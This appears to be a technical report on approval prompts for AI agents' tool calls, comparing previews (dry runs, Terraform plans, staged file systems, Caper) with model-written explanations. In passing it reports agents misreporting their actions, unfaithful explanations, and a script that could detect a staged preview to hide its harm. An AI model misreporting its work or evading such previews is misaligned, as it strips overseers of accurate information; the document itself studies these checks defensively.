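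### Checking a request without saving it

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across many machines. To change something, a client sends the server a description of the desired result, such as three copies of a web application. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, a client can add `dryRun=All` to a request that would create, change or delete an object. The server then checks permissions, fills in defaults, merges the change with any existing object and validates the result. It skips only the final step of saving the object, and returns what it would have saved. A reviewer can therefore see values that the server would add to the request.

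Organisations can install extra checks, called admission controllers, which may reject or alter a request. Some also have side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design proposal for dry runs, lists several built-in controllers that might, including the one that enforces limits on resource use. If the real request would trigger a controller with side effects, the server refuses the dry run. The reviewer then gets no preview, but the attempt does no harm. This protection depends on accurate declarations. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server processes a dry run only if every added controller is declared free of side effects during dry runs.

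A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so a developer can't give an agent credentials that allow only previews. A policy that lets dry runs skip the approval prompt should check for `?dryRun=All`, which prevents side effects, because `?dryRun` with no value allows them.

The dry run also stops before most of the work begins. After Kubernetes saves an object, other programs carry out the request, for example by starting the web application. According to Knative, a system for running applications on Kubernetes, these programs do nothing during a dry run and external systems are not involved. A request with a misspelled program name could therefore pass the dry run and fail later. Random names, creation times and assigned network addresses will also probably differ in the real run.

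### Working out a plan

HashiCorp's Terraform manages servers, databases and other infrastructure from text files that describe what should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform computes a plan by reading the current state of the real objects, comparing it with the text files, and proposing actions that would make the objects match the files.

Suppose an agent changes a database's name in one of these files. A diff would show one changed line. A plan, in simplified form, might show this:

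```text
-/+ database "billing" must be replaced
      name    = "subs-1" -> "subscriptions"    forces replacement
      address = "10.0.4.7" -> (known after apply)

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A line diff doesn't show whether an edit will update an object or destroy it. Suppose an agent changes a database's name in a Terraform file, and the cloud provider can't rename databases. Terraform would then destroy the database and create an empty one. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* has a harmless example, where a new secret key forces Terraform to replace a randomly generated name.

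In a Terraform plan, "known after apply" marks values that don't exist yet. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the plan lists a server's random name as unknown, and Terraform later generates the name "apt-zebra". A reviewer can usually accept an unknown name, but an unknown address in a firewall rule matters more because it determines who can connect. The reviewer may want to split that change in two so that the address exists before anyone approves the rule.

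Real infrastructure can also drift, meaning that somebody has changed it without using Terraform. A normal plan accounts for drift by first reading the real objects. The option `-refresh=false` skips that step to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. If an agent uses this option, the approval prompt should include that warning. Even a normal plan may not list all the drift. According to IBM, newer versions of Terraform list outside changes only if they relate directly to something the plan would modify. This keeps the plan short, and a reviewer can see the rest by requesting a refresh-only plan, which compares Terraform's records with the real objects.

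### Asking each command to describe itself

PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, can preview individual commands with the `-WhatIf` option. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* demonstrates this in a folder with three files. The command `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` lists all three files it would remove, including `importantfile.txt`, without removing any. A similar list would expose the mistake in call (a) by showing the specific targets that a broad pattern matches.

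PowerShell doesn't simulate the command. Each command's author has to put a check around every change:

```powershell
if ($PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess($email, 'Close account')) {
    Close-CustomerAccount $email
}
```

With `-WhatIf`, the `ShouldProcess` check prints a description and returns false, so PowerShell skips the code inside the `if` block. The function's author supplies the description, which may be uninformative. One of Marquette's sample functions deletes a file, but its preview reads only 'Performing the operation "Test-ShouldProcess" on target "myfile1.txt"'.

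A missing check is more dangerous. *Implementing ShouldProcess For Your Functions* (vexx32, 2018) describes functions that declare support for `-WhatIf` but contain no check. This is often fine if the function only calls other commands that support `-WhatIf`. Otherwise, the function accepts the option and makes the change anyway.

Marquette also warns that the `-WhatIf` setting doesn't carry over when code in one script module calls a function in another. Two modules that each preview correctly on their own can therefore make real changes when one calls the other. He advises authors to pass the setting explicitly and to assume that it won't carry over unless they have tested it. Likewise, a client should let an agent run `-WhatIf` without approval only for commands that somebody has tested, because a faulty preview could delete files before the reviewer sees a prompt.

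### Running the update and undoing it

A database transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. Other users normally don't see the changes until the client commits them, and until then the client can roll them back. In PostgreSQL 18, a client could preview call (a) like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE subscriptions
SET trial_end = '2027-01-31'
WHERE email LIKE '%ada%'
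RETURNING email, old.trial_end AS old_end, new.trial_end AS new_end;

ROLLBACK;
```

`RETURNING` lists every row that the statement changed, with its dates before and after. In older versions, the client has to read the old dates with a separate query first. The approval prompt could then show this:

```text
37 rows would change in subscriptions

email                        trial_end now    trial_end after
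office@canada-freight.test   2025-03-14       2027-01-31
adam@example.org             2026-10-20       2027-01-31
ada@example.com              2026-10-31       2027-01-31

34 more rows                                  Show all
Ran at 14:02 UTC and rolled back
```

A user who asked about one customer can see at once that 37 is wrong, and the sample shows why. It also shows that a company whose trial ended in 2025 would get it back, which is more serious than an unplanned extension. A client that simply showed the first three rows might leave that company out, so clients should put the largest changes first and let the reviewer open the full list.

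Rolling back a transaction doesn't undo everything, though. Some databases have triggers, code that runs automatically when a row changes. If a trigger on `subscriptions` contacts a mail server directly, the preview could send 37 emails about extensions that never happened, and approval would send them again. If the trigger adds messages to a table for another program to send later, the rollback removes them. The client could show the reviewer those messages before rolling back.

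The update also locks the 37 rows, so anyone else who tries to change them has to wait. This hardly matters if the client rolls back within milliseconds. But if the client keeps the transaction open until the reviewer answers, a slow reply could hold up the company's billing. The client should set a short time limit and finish the rollback before it shows the prompt.

Sequences, which databases use to hand out numbers such as order IDs, are another exception. PostgreSQL never returns a number to a sequence after a rollback, because other transactions would otherwise have to wait for it. If a trigger gives each change a numbered entry in an audit log, the preview of call (a) uses up 37 numbers, and an auditor may later wonder why they are missing from the log. A statement can also set a sequence to a new value, and Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a copy of PostgreSQL's documentation,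 warns that such a change is immediately visible to other transactions and survives a rollback. Previewing that statement would therefore change the sequence permanently.

The agent's SQL can also end the transaction. If it contains an update followed by `COMMIT`, the change becomes permanent before the client runs `ROLLBACK`. The client should parse the SQL and refuse to preview anything that contains transaction commands. This check must also account for the database in use, because MySQL commits automatically when it runs certain statements, including `DROP TABLE`.

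For call (a), the client can avoid all of these risks by searching with the same `WHERE` clause. The search finds the same 37 rows and their current dates, and the payload already contains the new date. A transaction is worth its risks only when the effects go beyond the rows a statement selects. Deleting a customer, for example, might also delete that customer's invoices. Running such a statement on a recent copy of the database, with no connection to mail or payment services, is safer.

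### Staging file changes with YoloFS

A command that changes files can run on a staged copy too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking for approval.

An analysis of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files found 31 in which part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command without its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs a script that can do anything the user can do. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

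YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real files. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the changes there. When a command deletes or renames a file, YoloFS only records that the path is now empty or leads somewhere else. Later commands run against the changed version, so the agent can edit, build and test a program as usual without changing the original files.

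After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, modified, deleted or renamed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end of the session, the user sees the combined changes and can commit them, discard them or leave them for later. The agent cannot commit or discard them. The review covers every file the agent could reach, whereas a Git diff covers only one repository and omits files the user has told Git to ignore. The wider coverage matters because 42% of the harmful cases whose scope was known affected something outside the project.

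In the constructed example, YoloFS would stage call (b), so a billing program running outside YoloFS would keep reading the 30-day limit, even if it reloads its settings automatically. But the user's review would show only a changed number in a file. To preview the effect on customers, the client would have to run the billing program's calculations on test data with the old and new limits and compare the results.

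Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten of the tasks and asked the user about the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, an installer replaced two configuration files, which Claude Code considered "safe and expected for a dependency installation".

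Those three changes remained staged, so a user could have rejected them. But a script answered the prompts in these experiments, and no human reviewer took part. Zhong and colleagues also kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code so that the agent could detect unexpected effects more easily. The results are good evidence that agents can use reports of file changes, but they don't show how many bad changes a person would catch in a final review.

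On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of user interactions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, by running commands in a restricted environment first. These averages leave out the final review, where YoloFS puts much of the user's work, because they count only decisions the agent needed in order to continue. One performance test, which included building the Linux kernel, ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. To review that many, a user would need them grouped and folded, as with large patches.

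Some effects can't be staged. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command reads a protected path, and refuses access if no answer arrives in time. It doesn't cover changes to databases, web applications or cloud services, so it would not hold back call (a), which changes rows on a database server, not the agent's files.

### When a preview is evidence about the real run

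A program will do the same thing twice if it receives the same inputs, starts from the same state, has no effects outside the system that the preview controls, and makes no random choices. A preview can still be useful when one of these conditions fails, but the reviewer needs to know which part of it to trust.

Sending an email breaks the condition about outside effects. Suppose the agent wants to tell Ada about her longer trial. The client can show the recipient, subject and full text exactly as the mail server will receive them, but it can't check before sending whether the message will arrive. If the recipient is a mailing list whose members are stored on the mail server, the client can show who will receive the message only if it can read the member list.

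Many payment services have a test mode, in which an agent could try a €50 refund without moving money. The test would catch a missing amount or an invalid currency. But test mode uses separate accounts, so a successful test wouldn't show whether the real payment is still refundable or whether somebody has already refunded it. A client should present the result as a check of the request, because "Refund succeeded in preview" suggests that the real refund will succeed too.

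The date can change what a program does even when its payload stays the same. Suppose a script closes every trial that ended before today, and a preview at 23:50 on 31 October lists four trials. If the reviewer approves the script at 00:05, it will also close the trials that ended on 31 October. The script should take the date as an argument, so that the reviewer can see and approve the date it will use.

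A similar remedy works for random choices. If a script gives a discount to 100 customers picked at random, a preview can reliably show how many customers will get it, but not which ones. The client can make the selection during the preview and pass the resulting list to the real run, so that the customers shown are the ones who get the discount.

A dry-run option changes a command's input, so the preview may not match the real run. A command run with `-WhatIf` skips the code that makes the change, so the preview can't reveal a mistake in that code. A malicious script could also check whether it is running on a staged copy and do nothing harmful until it runs on real files.

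YoloFS avoids several of these problems because it installs the files that the user reviewed instead of running the command again. Even if the command used the date or a random number, the result can't change after the review. Caper, the approval system built by Wu and colleagues, also keeps the result of an approved run, although a model makes the approval decision. A transaction could work this way too if the client held it open and committed it after approval, but it would hold its locks until the reviewer decided.

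### Between the preview and the run

Even an accurate preview can go out of date. Suppose another customer whose address contains "ada" signs up after call (a) is previewed. The reviewer approves a change to 37 rows, but the call changes 38. The delay between preview and approval is usually short when a user is waiting at the screen, but it could last all weekend if the approval request goes to a colleague by email.

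Terraform narrows the gap between preview and execution with saved plans. By default, `terraform plan` produces a speculative plan, which users can't apply later. HashiCorp warns that other changes made in the meantime may alter the plan's effect, and advises users to check the final plan before applying it. If the user saves the plan to a file and applies it later, Terraform performs only the actions in that file.

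Terraform also refuses a saved plan if its own records have changed. Another participant explains the check in kansberry's forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Terraform's records carry a serial number, which increases each time it saves a new version. A saved plan includes the number from the records it was based on, and Terraform rejects the plan if the latest number is different. This catches changes that someone else makes through Terraform, but it would miss a change made by hand in a cloud provider's control panel, because that wouldn't alter the serial number.

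Saved plans create a new difficulty for approval prompts. The command that applies one looks like this:

```bash
terraform apply "tfplan"
```

The payload shows only a file name, and Terraform runs a saved plan without asking for confirmation. The client therefore has to read the plan with `terraform show` and display the result before the command runs. The approval should cover a hash of the plan file, because the agent could otherwise replace the file's contents and keep the name. The client should also protect any copy of the file it stores, because Terraform hides values marked as sensitive when it displays a plan but writes them to the plan file in plain text.

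Kubernetes gives each object a resource version that changes whenever the object is modified. If a client includes the version it read in an update, the server rejects the update with a "409 Conflict" error when that version is out of date. An approval client can save the version with the preview and send it with the real request, which then fails if the object has changed since the preview. This check doesn't detect changes to other objects that affect how that object behaves.

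For call (a), a client could check the whole set of affected rows:

1. During the preview, save each row's ID, old date and new date.
2. After approval, start a new transaction and run the statement again.
3. Compare the changed rows with the saved list.
4. Commit if they match. Otherwise, roll back and show the reviewer a new preview.

Comparing only row counts would be easier but less reliable. If one customer left and another joined, the count would still be 37, but the statement would affect someone new. The second run can still set off triggers, so if any of them send mail, the check needs to happen before the update. The client can lock and read the matching rows, compare them with the saved list, and then change only those rows.

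In the example, the reviewer would refuse call (a) before this check. The agent might then propose the same update with `WHERE email = 'ada@example.com'`, and the preview would show one row, with Ada's current date and the new one. If someone changed her current date while the prompt was open, the client would detect that it no longer matched the preview and ask for approval again.

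## Inline explanations

A preview of the corrected update shows one row and its new date, but not why the agent wants to change it. An inline explanation can give that reason and can also describe a call that the reviewer finds hard to read. But a model writes the explanation, so the reviewer has to judge it as well as the call.

### Description, reason and risk note

An explanation can describe what the call does, give a reason for proposing it and note its risks. A reviewer has to check each of these against something different.

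| Part | Example for call (a) | What the reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Sets a new trial end date for every email containing 'ada'" | The payload, except for the number of customers |
| Reason | "You asked for a longer trial for Ada" | The conversation |
| Risk note | "Low risk: nothing is deleted" | The payload for the fact, but not for the word "low" |

A reason can also be a claim about what led the model to propose the call, which reviewers can't confirm from the payload or the conversation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, cite experiments in which a model's stated reasoning omitted things that had influenced its answer. People may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a finding that users who saw only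 unfaithful explanations trusted them as much as genuine ones. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text.

Reasons that involve numbers are easier to test. Suppose the agent justifies call (b), which raises the trial limit from 30 to 60 days, by saying "Ada's longer trial has to fit under the limit". Her trial now ends on 31 October 2026, so the extension alone adds 92 days. That would exceed even the 60-day limit, so a reviewer who does the sum has grounds to refuse the edit.

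Risk levels are hard to check because "low" has no fixed meaning. A warning such as "Changes other customers' trials if their addresses contain 'ada'" is more useful because it describes a harm the reviewer can look for.

### Who writes the explanation

It makes sense for the agent to explain why it proposes an action, because it has access to the conversation, but its explanation may repeat a mistake it made in the payload.

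A second model given only the payload can't repeat a misreading of the conversation. The client can send it the call in a new conversation and ask for a short description, a risk level and the kind of harm, such as data deletion. If no answer arrives within a few seconds, the client can show the approval prompt without the explanation. For call (a), this model would probably describe an update to every customer whose email contains "ada", but it couldn't warn that the user meant only one person, because its input doesn't include the request. It would also have to guess what a command such as `python3 setup.py` does, unless the client sent it the script too.

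The tool's server can add counts from its data, but many servers supply only a description of the tool that is the same for every call.

A client could therefore take the reason for an action from the agent, the description of it from a second model and any counts from the server. If the agent's own description is "Extends Ada's trial" and the second model's is "Updates every customer whose email contains 'ada'", the client should show both, because the difference warns the reviewer that something may be wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on reviewers.

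### What coding agents request and display

OpenAI's Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. To run a command outside it, the model has to ask for extra permissions. The instructions in the code change *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead* ask the model for one sentence on why the command needs those permissions, but not for a description of what the command does. They also tell the model not to let the restrictions deter it from attempting the user's task. A reviewer should therefore read the sentence as an argument for approval, not as a neutral assessment.

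People can write justifications too. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how a user can make Codex ask before it runs certain commands outside the sandbox. Its example rule covers `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request, and includes the note "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval". The agent can't influence this note, because a person wrote it in advance. But the note explains the rule, so it would be the same for every command that matches.

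Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of a person. According to OpenAI, that model returns a rationale with its decision, and after a denial the agent must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user.

In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a Cursor user asks for a button that explains a command. A respondent agrees that the prompt shows only why Cursor paused and gives little help with chained commands and less common tools. The user can already ask for an explanation in the chat, but finds this option easy to miss while choosing between "Run once" and "Skip". A button would spare people who can read the command an explanation they don't need, but somebody who has confidently misread it would have no reason to press the button. The user also suggests highlighting risky patterns such as recursive deletion, which fixed code could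 do in every prompt.

The bug report to GitLab about raw JSON sensibly proposes a model-written summary only if the tool's description doesn't already supply one.

### Explanation-bound tool execution

Zhu and Wang treat an explanation as a set of claims that software can check. Their procedure works like this:

1. The agent sends the tool call with a structured explanation. Its fields include the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk level, the agent's uncertainty and any untrusted sources in its context. It also includes hashes that identify the current request, policy and payload.
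2. The server loads its own records. These include a record of what the user's request permits, the registered facts about the tool, the current policy and whether the agent's context contains untrusted material.
3. The server compares the claims with these records and the payload. A match counts as "allow", missing or uncertain information as "review", and a contradiction as "deny".
4. The most restrictive result wins. A high-risk tool goes to review even if every claim matches.
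5. If a reviewer approves the call, the server has to load the current facts and check everything again before the call runs.

The server refuses a call if, for example, the explanation names the wrong tool or target, omits an untrusted source or relies on an outdated version of the request. The server ignores the free-text summary when making this decision, so the agent can't pass the checks by writing a persuasive one. If the agent declares high uncertainty, the call goes to review, but declaring low uncertainty gives the agent no advantage.

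For a numerical limit, the server requires

*p* ≤ *c* ≤ *r*

where *p* is the number of records in the payload, *c* is the number the agent claims and *r* is the number the request permits. Suppose a tool accepted a list of customers, and the agent listed 37 when the request permitted one. No value of *c* satisfies 37 ≤ *c* ≤ 1, so no explanation could get the call through.

Call (a) is harder because its payload contains a pattern instead of a number. The server would have no value for *p* and would send the call to a person. Zhu and Wang's design has a place for evidence from a preliminary check, such as a row count, but their prototype doesn't use it. They recommend showing reviewers the limits and the failed checks prominently. For call (a), a prompt that followed this advice might include:

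```text
Agent's claim                  Server's check
Tool: execute_sql              Matches the call
Operation: update              Matches the request
Customers: at most 1           UNKNOWN: the call gives no number
Risk: low                      CONFLICT: the server rates this tool high
```

The reviewer now knows which claim needs attention, although the prompt still doesn't reveal that 37 rows match.

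Zhu and Wang tested the checks on 136 scenarios of their own. When the software accepted any non-empty justification, it allowed 60 of the 96 calls with serious contradictions. With all the checks, it allowed none. The correct outcomes came from the same rules that the software follows, so a perfect score shows that the software implements its rules, but not that the rules would catch an agent's real mistakes. In a test based on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, the existing controls already sent all 12 attacks to review, and the new checks refused them instead.

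No people took part in these tests. The design also assumes that the server's record of the request is correct, so something has to reliably turn "extend Ada's trial" into "one customer". Zhu and Wang warn that verified claims may make reviewers more confident even when the records behind them are wrong.

### How accurate model-written descriptions are

There is little direct evidence on how often agents misdescribe their own tool calls. The closest may be a pilot by Zhu and Wang, in which four models each wrote two structured explanations for each of 12 invented tasks. The prompt included the server's facts and an instruction to describe the action truthfully.

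| Model | Attempts that led to the correct decision |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 24 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 of 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 7 of 24 |

DeepSeek failed eight times, each time because the hosting service returned no answer. The software couldn't parse Nemotron's output in 17 of 24 attempts. The models then got feedback and another try. Eight attempts went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, so asking a model to correct its explanation doesn't necessarily improve it.

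The pilot mostly measured whether models could fill in a form when they already had the facts. A model that has misread `%ada%` lacks those facts, so its explanation could fit the form perfectly and still be wrong about who is affected.

Agents sometimes misreport actions they have already taken. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to order food through an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, when the cart contained only two. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, found that such errors can destroy users' trust and suggested that software flag any mismatch between the agent's summary and the screen. A client can run a similar check before an action by comparing the tables, files or recipients named in the description with those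 in the payload.

### Do explanations improve judgement?

Most experiments on whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes have studied its answers rather than actions awaiting approval. The earlier experiments gave little reason to expect that explanations help.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants saw suggested answers from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Those who also saw explanations weren't significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. Explanations often helped when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and LSAT questions they made people more likely to accept its mistakes. They didn't have this effect on the book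 reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's errors there unaided.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations help under some conditions. Across five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some groups also saw the AI's route highlighted. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, because following it was much easier than solving the maze.

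The format also mattered. A route written as "left, up, right" helped no more than having no explanation. When the route was drawn as a line that turned blue after passing through a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers' software always showed the AI's mistakes accurately. "Extends Ada's trial" leaves out the part that would reveal the error, like a route drawn without the wall.

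*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier studies. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made checking possible in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the pair did not. The remaining three showed an improvement, but confidence scores produced it without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so the outcomes may have influenced their classification.

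More recent experiments use explanations by language models. Palod and colleagues gave five groups of 25 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. The last column below follows from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
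|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |

No explanation in Palod and colleagues' study brought people far above the 50% accuracy they would have reached by guessing. Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones, and people who saw the full reasoning were as accurate overall as those who saw both sides, at about 60%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so gaps of five or six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

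*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much larger benefit with LSAT questions. When participants saw a language model's explanations, they agreed with 89% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 48% of its wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% when they saw only the answer. LSAT questions contain all the information needed to solve them, so readers can check an explanation against the text, which fits Fok and Weld's theory. Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on LSAT questions, possibly because they limited their explanations to two sentences and wrote supporting arguments even for wrong answers.

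A reviewer who can read SQL is like the LSAT participants, because they can check the description against the statement on the same screen. A reviewer who can't is more like the graduates with problems they couldn't solve, and may just be convinced by the explanation.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a task closer to approving actions, in which participants checked an agent's work. They ran three studies with 12 people each. In the second, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. In the third study, an improved display helped participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than with the old display.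 The groups were small, and the results may not carry over to decisions made before an action because the agent had already finished its work.

### An explanation that a reviewer can refute

A reviewer could check every word of "Extends Ada's trial to 31 January 2027" and find nothing wrong, because the problem is the 36 other customers it leaves out. The agent needs to commit to something that would be false if the call affected them:

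```text
YOU ASKED                                    copied from the chat
  "extend Ada's trial to 31 January 2027"

WHAT WILL RUN                                       exact payload
  UPDATE subscriptions
  SET trial_end = '2027-01-31'
  WHERE email LIKE '%ada%'

THE AGENT'S EXPLANATION                               not checked
  Does       Sets trial_end for every email containing "ada"
  Expects    1 row to change: ada@example.com
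  Assumes    No other customer's email contains "ada"
  Against    I haven't counted the matching rows
```

A reviewer who thinks of a customer called Adam can now refute the assumption without running a query. The client can test "1 row" by running a count query, and replace "not checked" with "37 rows match". The line headed "Against" is adapted from Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations. It is worth trying, but if the same general doubt appears in every prompt, reviewers will learn to skip it.

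A developer can get these lines by making them required arguments in the tool's schema. The schema can ensure that the agent fills them in, but not that it does so honestly or thoughtfully, so "Assumes: nothing" would pass. The client, rather than the agent, should copy the request from the conversation, because an agent that misunderstood the request would probably also misquote it.

Web pages, files and other outside material that an agent reads can influence its explanation, so the client should label who wrote the explanation and show it separately from the payload. Clear labels also prevent accidental confusion. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one participant mistook a technical description of a web page for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. The client should draw the labels and borders itself and show the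 explanation as plain text of limited length. Otherwise, the explanation could imitate the payload box or push it off the screen.

The payload should come before the explanation. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an explanation before forming their own view tended to stay close to the explanation. Hiding the explanation altogether also has a drawback, because participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* found it harder to follow an agent when its descriptions or reasoning were hidden.

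An approval normally covers the payload and not the explanation, so a reviewer who approves a statement described as changing one row has still authorised it even if it changes 37. The client can make the stated row count binding by including it in the approval and refusing to commit the update if more than one row changes.

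## When a preview serves better than an explanation

A reviewer who sees that call (a) would change 37 rows doesn't have to trust a description of the SQL. But the client can count those rows only because it can search the table first. A preview shows an action's effects but not its purpose, and is possible only when software can read, copy or restore the state involved. An explanation can give the purpose and can be written for any action, including one that can't be tried first, but it may be wrong.

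Previews are most useful when the text of a call reveals little about its effects. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. In two different projects, the agent proposes the same command:

```bash
make clean && make
```

The program `make` runs the commands listed under `clean` in a file called the Makefile. In one project, those commands delete only `build/`, a folder that `make` can recreate. In the other, they delete `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. The explanation "Removes build files and recompiles the program" sounds equally reasonable for both projects.

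### How Caper observes a command

Caper, Wu and colleagues' approval system, runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command in the container once, with a time limit, and holds back the output from the agent. A tracing program records which processes start, which files they read or change, and which connections they attempt.
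3. Caper condenses this record into a short effects report.
4. A language model, the approver, receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block", with a confidence score and a short reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent, so the command never runs a second time. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

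A full trace would be useless to most readers. On one benchmark the median trace was 62.5 KB, and most of a typical trace records routine work such as loading software libraries. The median effects report was 0.9 KB. It keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files it includes a diff. For output and connections, it also lists what the same process had read beforehand, which can reveal that a password was about to leave the project. When Caper omits events to save space, the report includes a count of them.

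The reports for the two `make clean` commands would list different deleted folders, and the approver could compare each list with the request to remove build files.

### What the effects report added

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks. In each one, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested work but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. Each dangerous task is paired with one that has the same request and command, but whose tool does no damage. An approver that always blocks or always allows therefore fails one task in each pair.

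With no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. The researchers then varied what the approver received:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
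| The same, with observed effects but no file contents | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Command and observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Of these, the predicted effects are closest to an inline explanation. A model read the command and the files it refers to, then described what it expected to happen. With these predictions, the approver stopped most of the damage but still blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty a prediction leaves. With observed effects, the approver blocked only one harmless twin. Damage occurred in eight tasks with observed effects and four with predicted ones, but each task ran only once, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

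When Caper left out the diffs of changed files, the number of tasks in which a file was lost to overwriting rose from three to ten, while deletions hardly changed. A report can show a deletion by naming the file, but "1 file modified" could describe a useful edit or one that destroys the file's contents. Previews for people should therefore include the changed content as well as the file's name.

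The approver in all these tests was a language model, so the results show that observed effects contain information the command's text lacks, but not whether a tired reviewer would notice `src/` in a list of deleted folders. A further test gives some reason for caution. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but damage rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The rise may be due to chance, but observed effects clearly didn't help this model stop more damage. They may mostly have made it more likely to approve commands, whether safe or harmful, and a detailed preview could have the same effect on a person who skims it.

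The approver did best without the conversation, probably because of the kind of harm in the benchmark. Destroying an unrelated file looks wrong whatever the user asked for, so the approver didn't need to know the request. For call (a) it would, because extending 37 trials would be correct if the user had asked for all 37.

### Caper, YoloFS and the cost of looking first

YoloFS relies on the agent to undo harmful changes before the user's final review. On the same 102 dangerous tasks, 35.3% ended in damage with YoloFS and 7.8% with Caper. A fairer comparison uses a version of Caper that ran inside Claude Code, as YoloFS did. With that version, 6.9% of tasks ended in damage and 40.2% finished safely, compared with 22.5% finishing safely with YoloFS.

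The YoloFS results depended on whether the agent recognised its own mistake. Only three of the 66 runs in which it undid something ended in damage, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. This is good evidence for giving the decision to a separate approver. It is weaker evidence against YoloFS as a whole, because the researchers judged the staged files before any user could reject them.

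Wu and colleagues also used SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks with a wider range of harms, including leaked passwords. Harm occurred in 6.7% of its tasks with Caper, 14.8% with the best of the six existing systems they tested, and 19.7% with no approval. These figures use the researchers' own corrections to SABER's scoring, but Caper also came first under the original scoring. But the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%), and it more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

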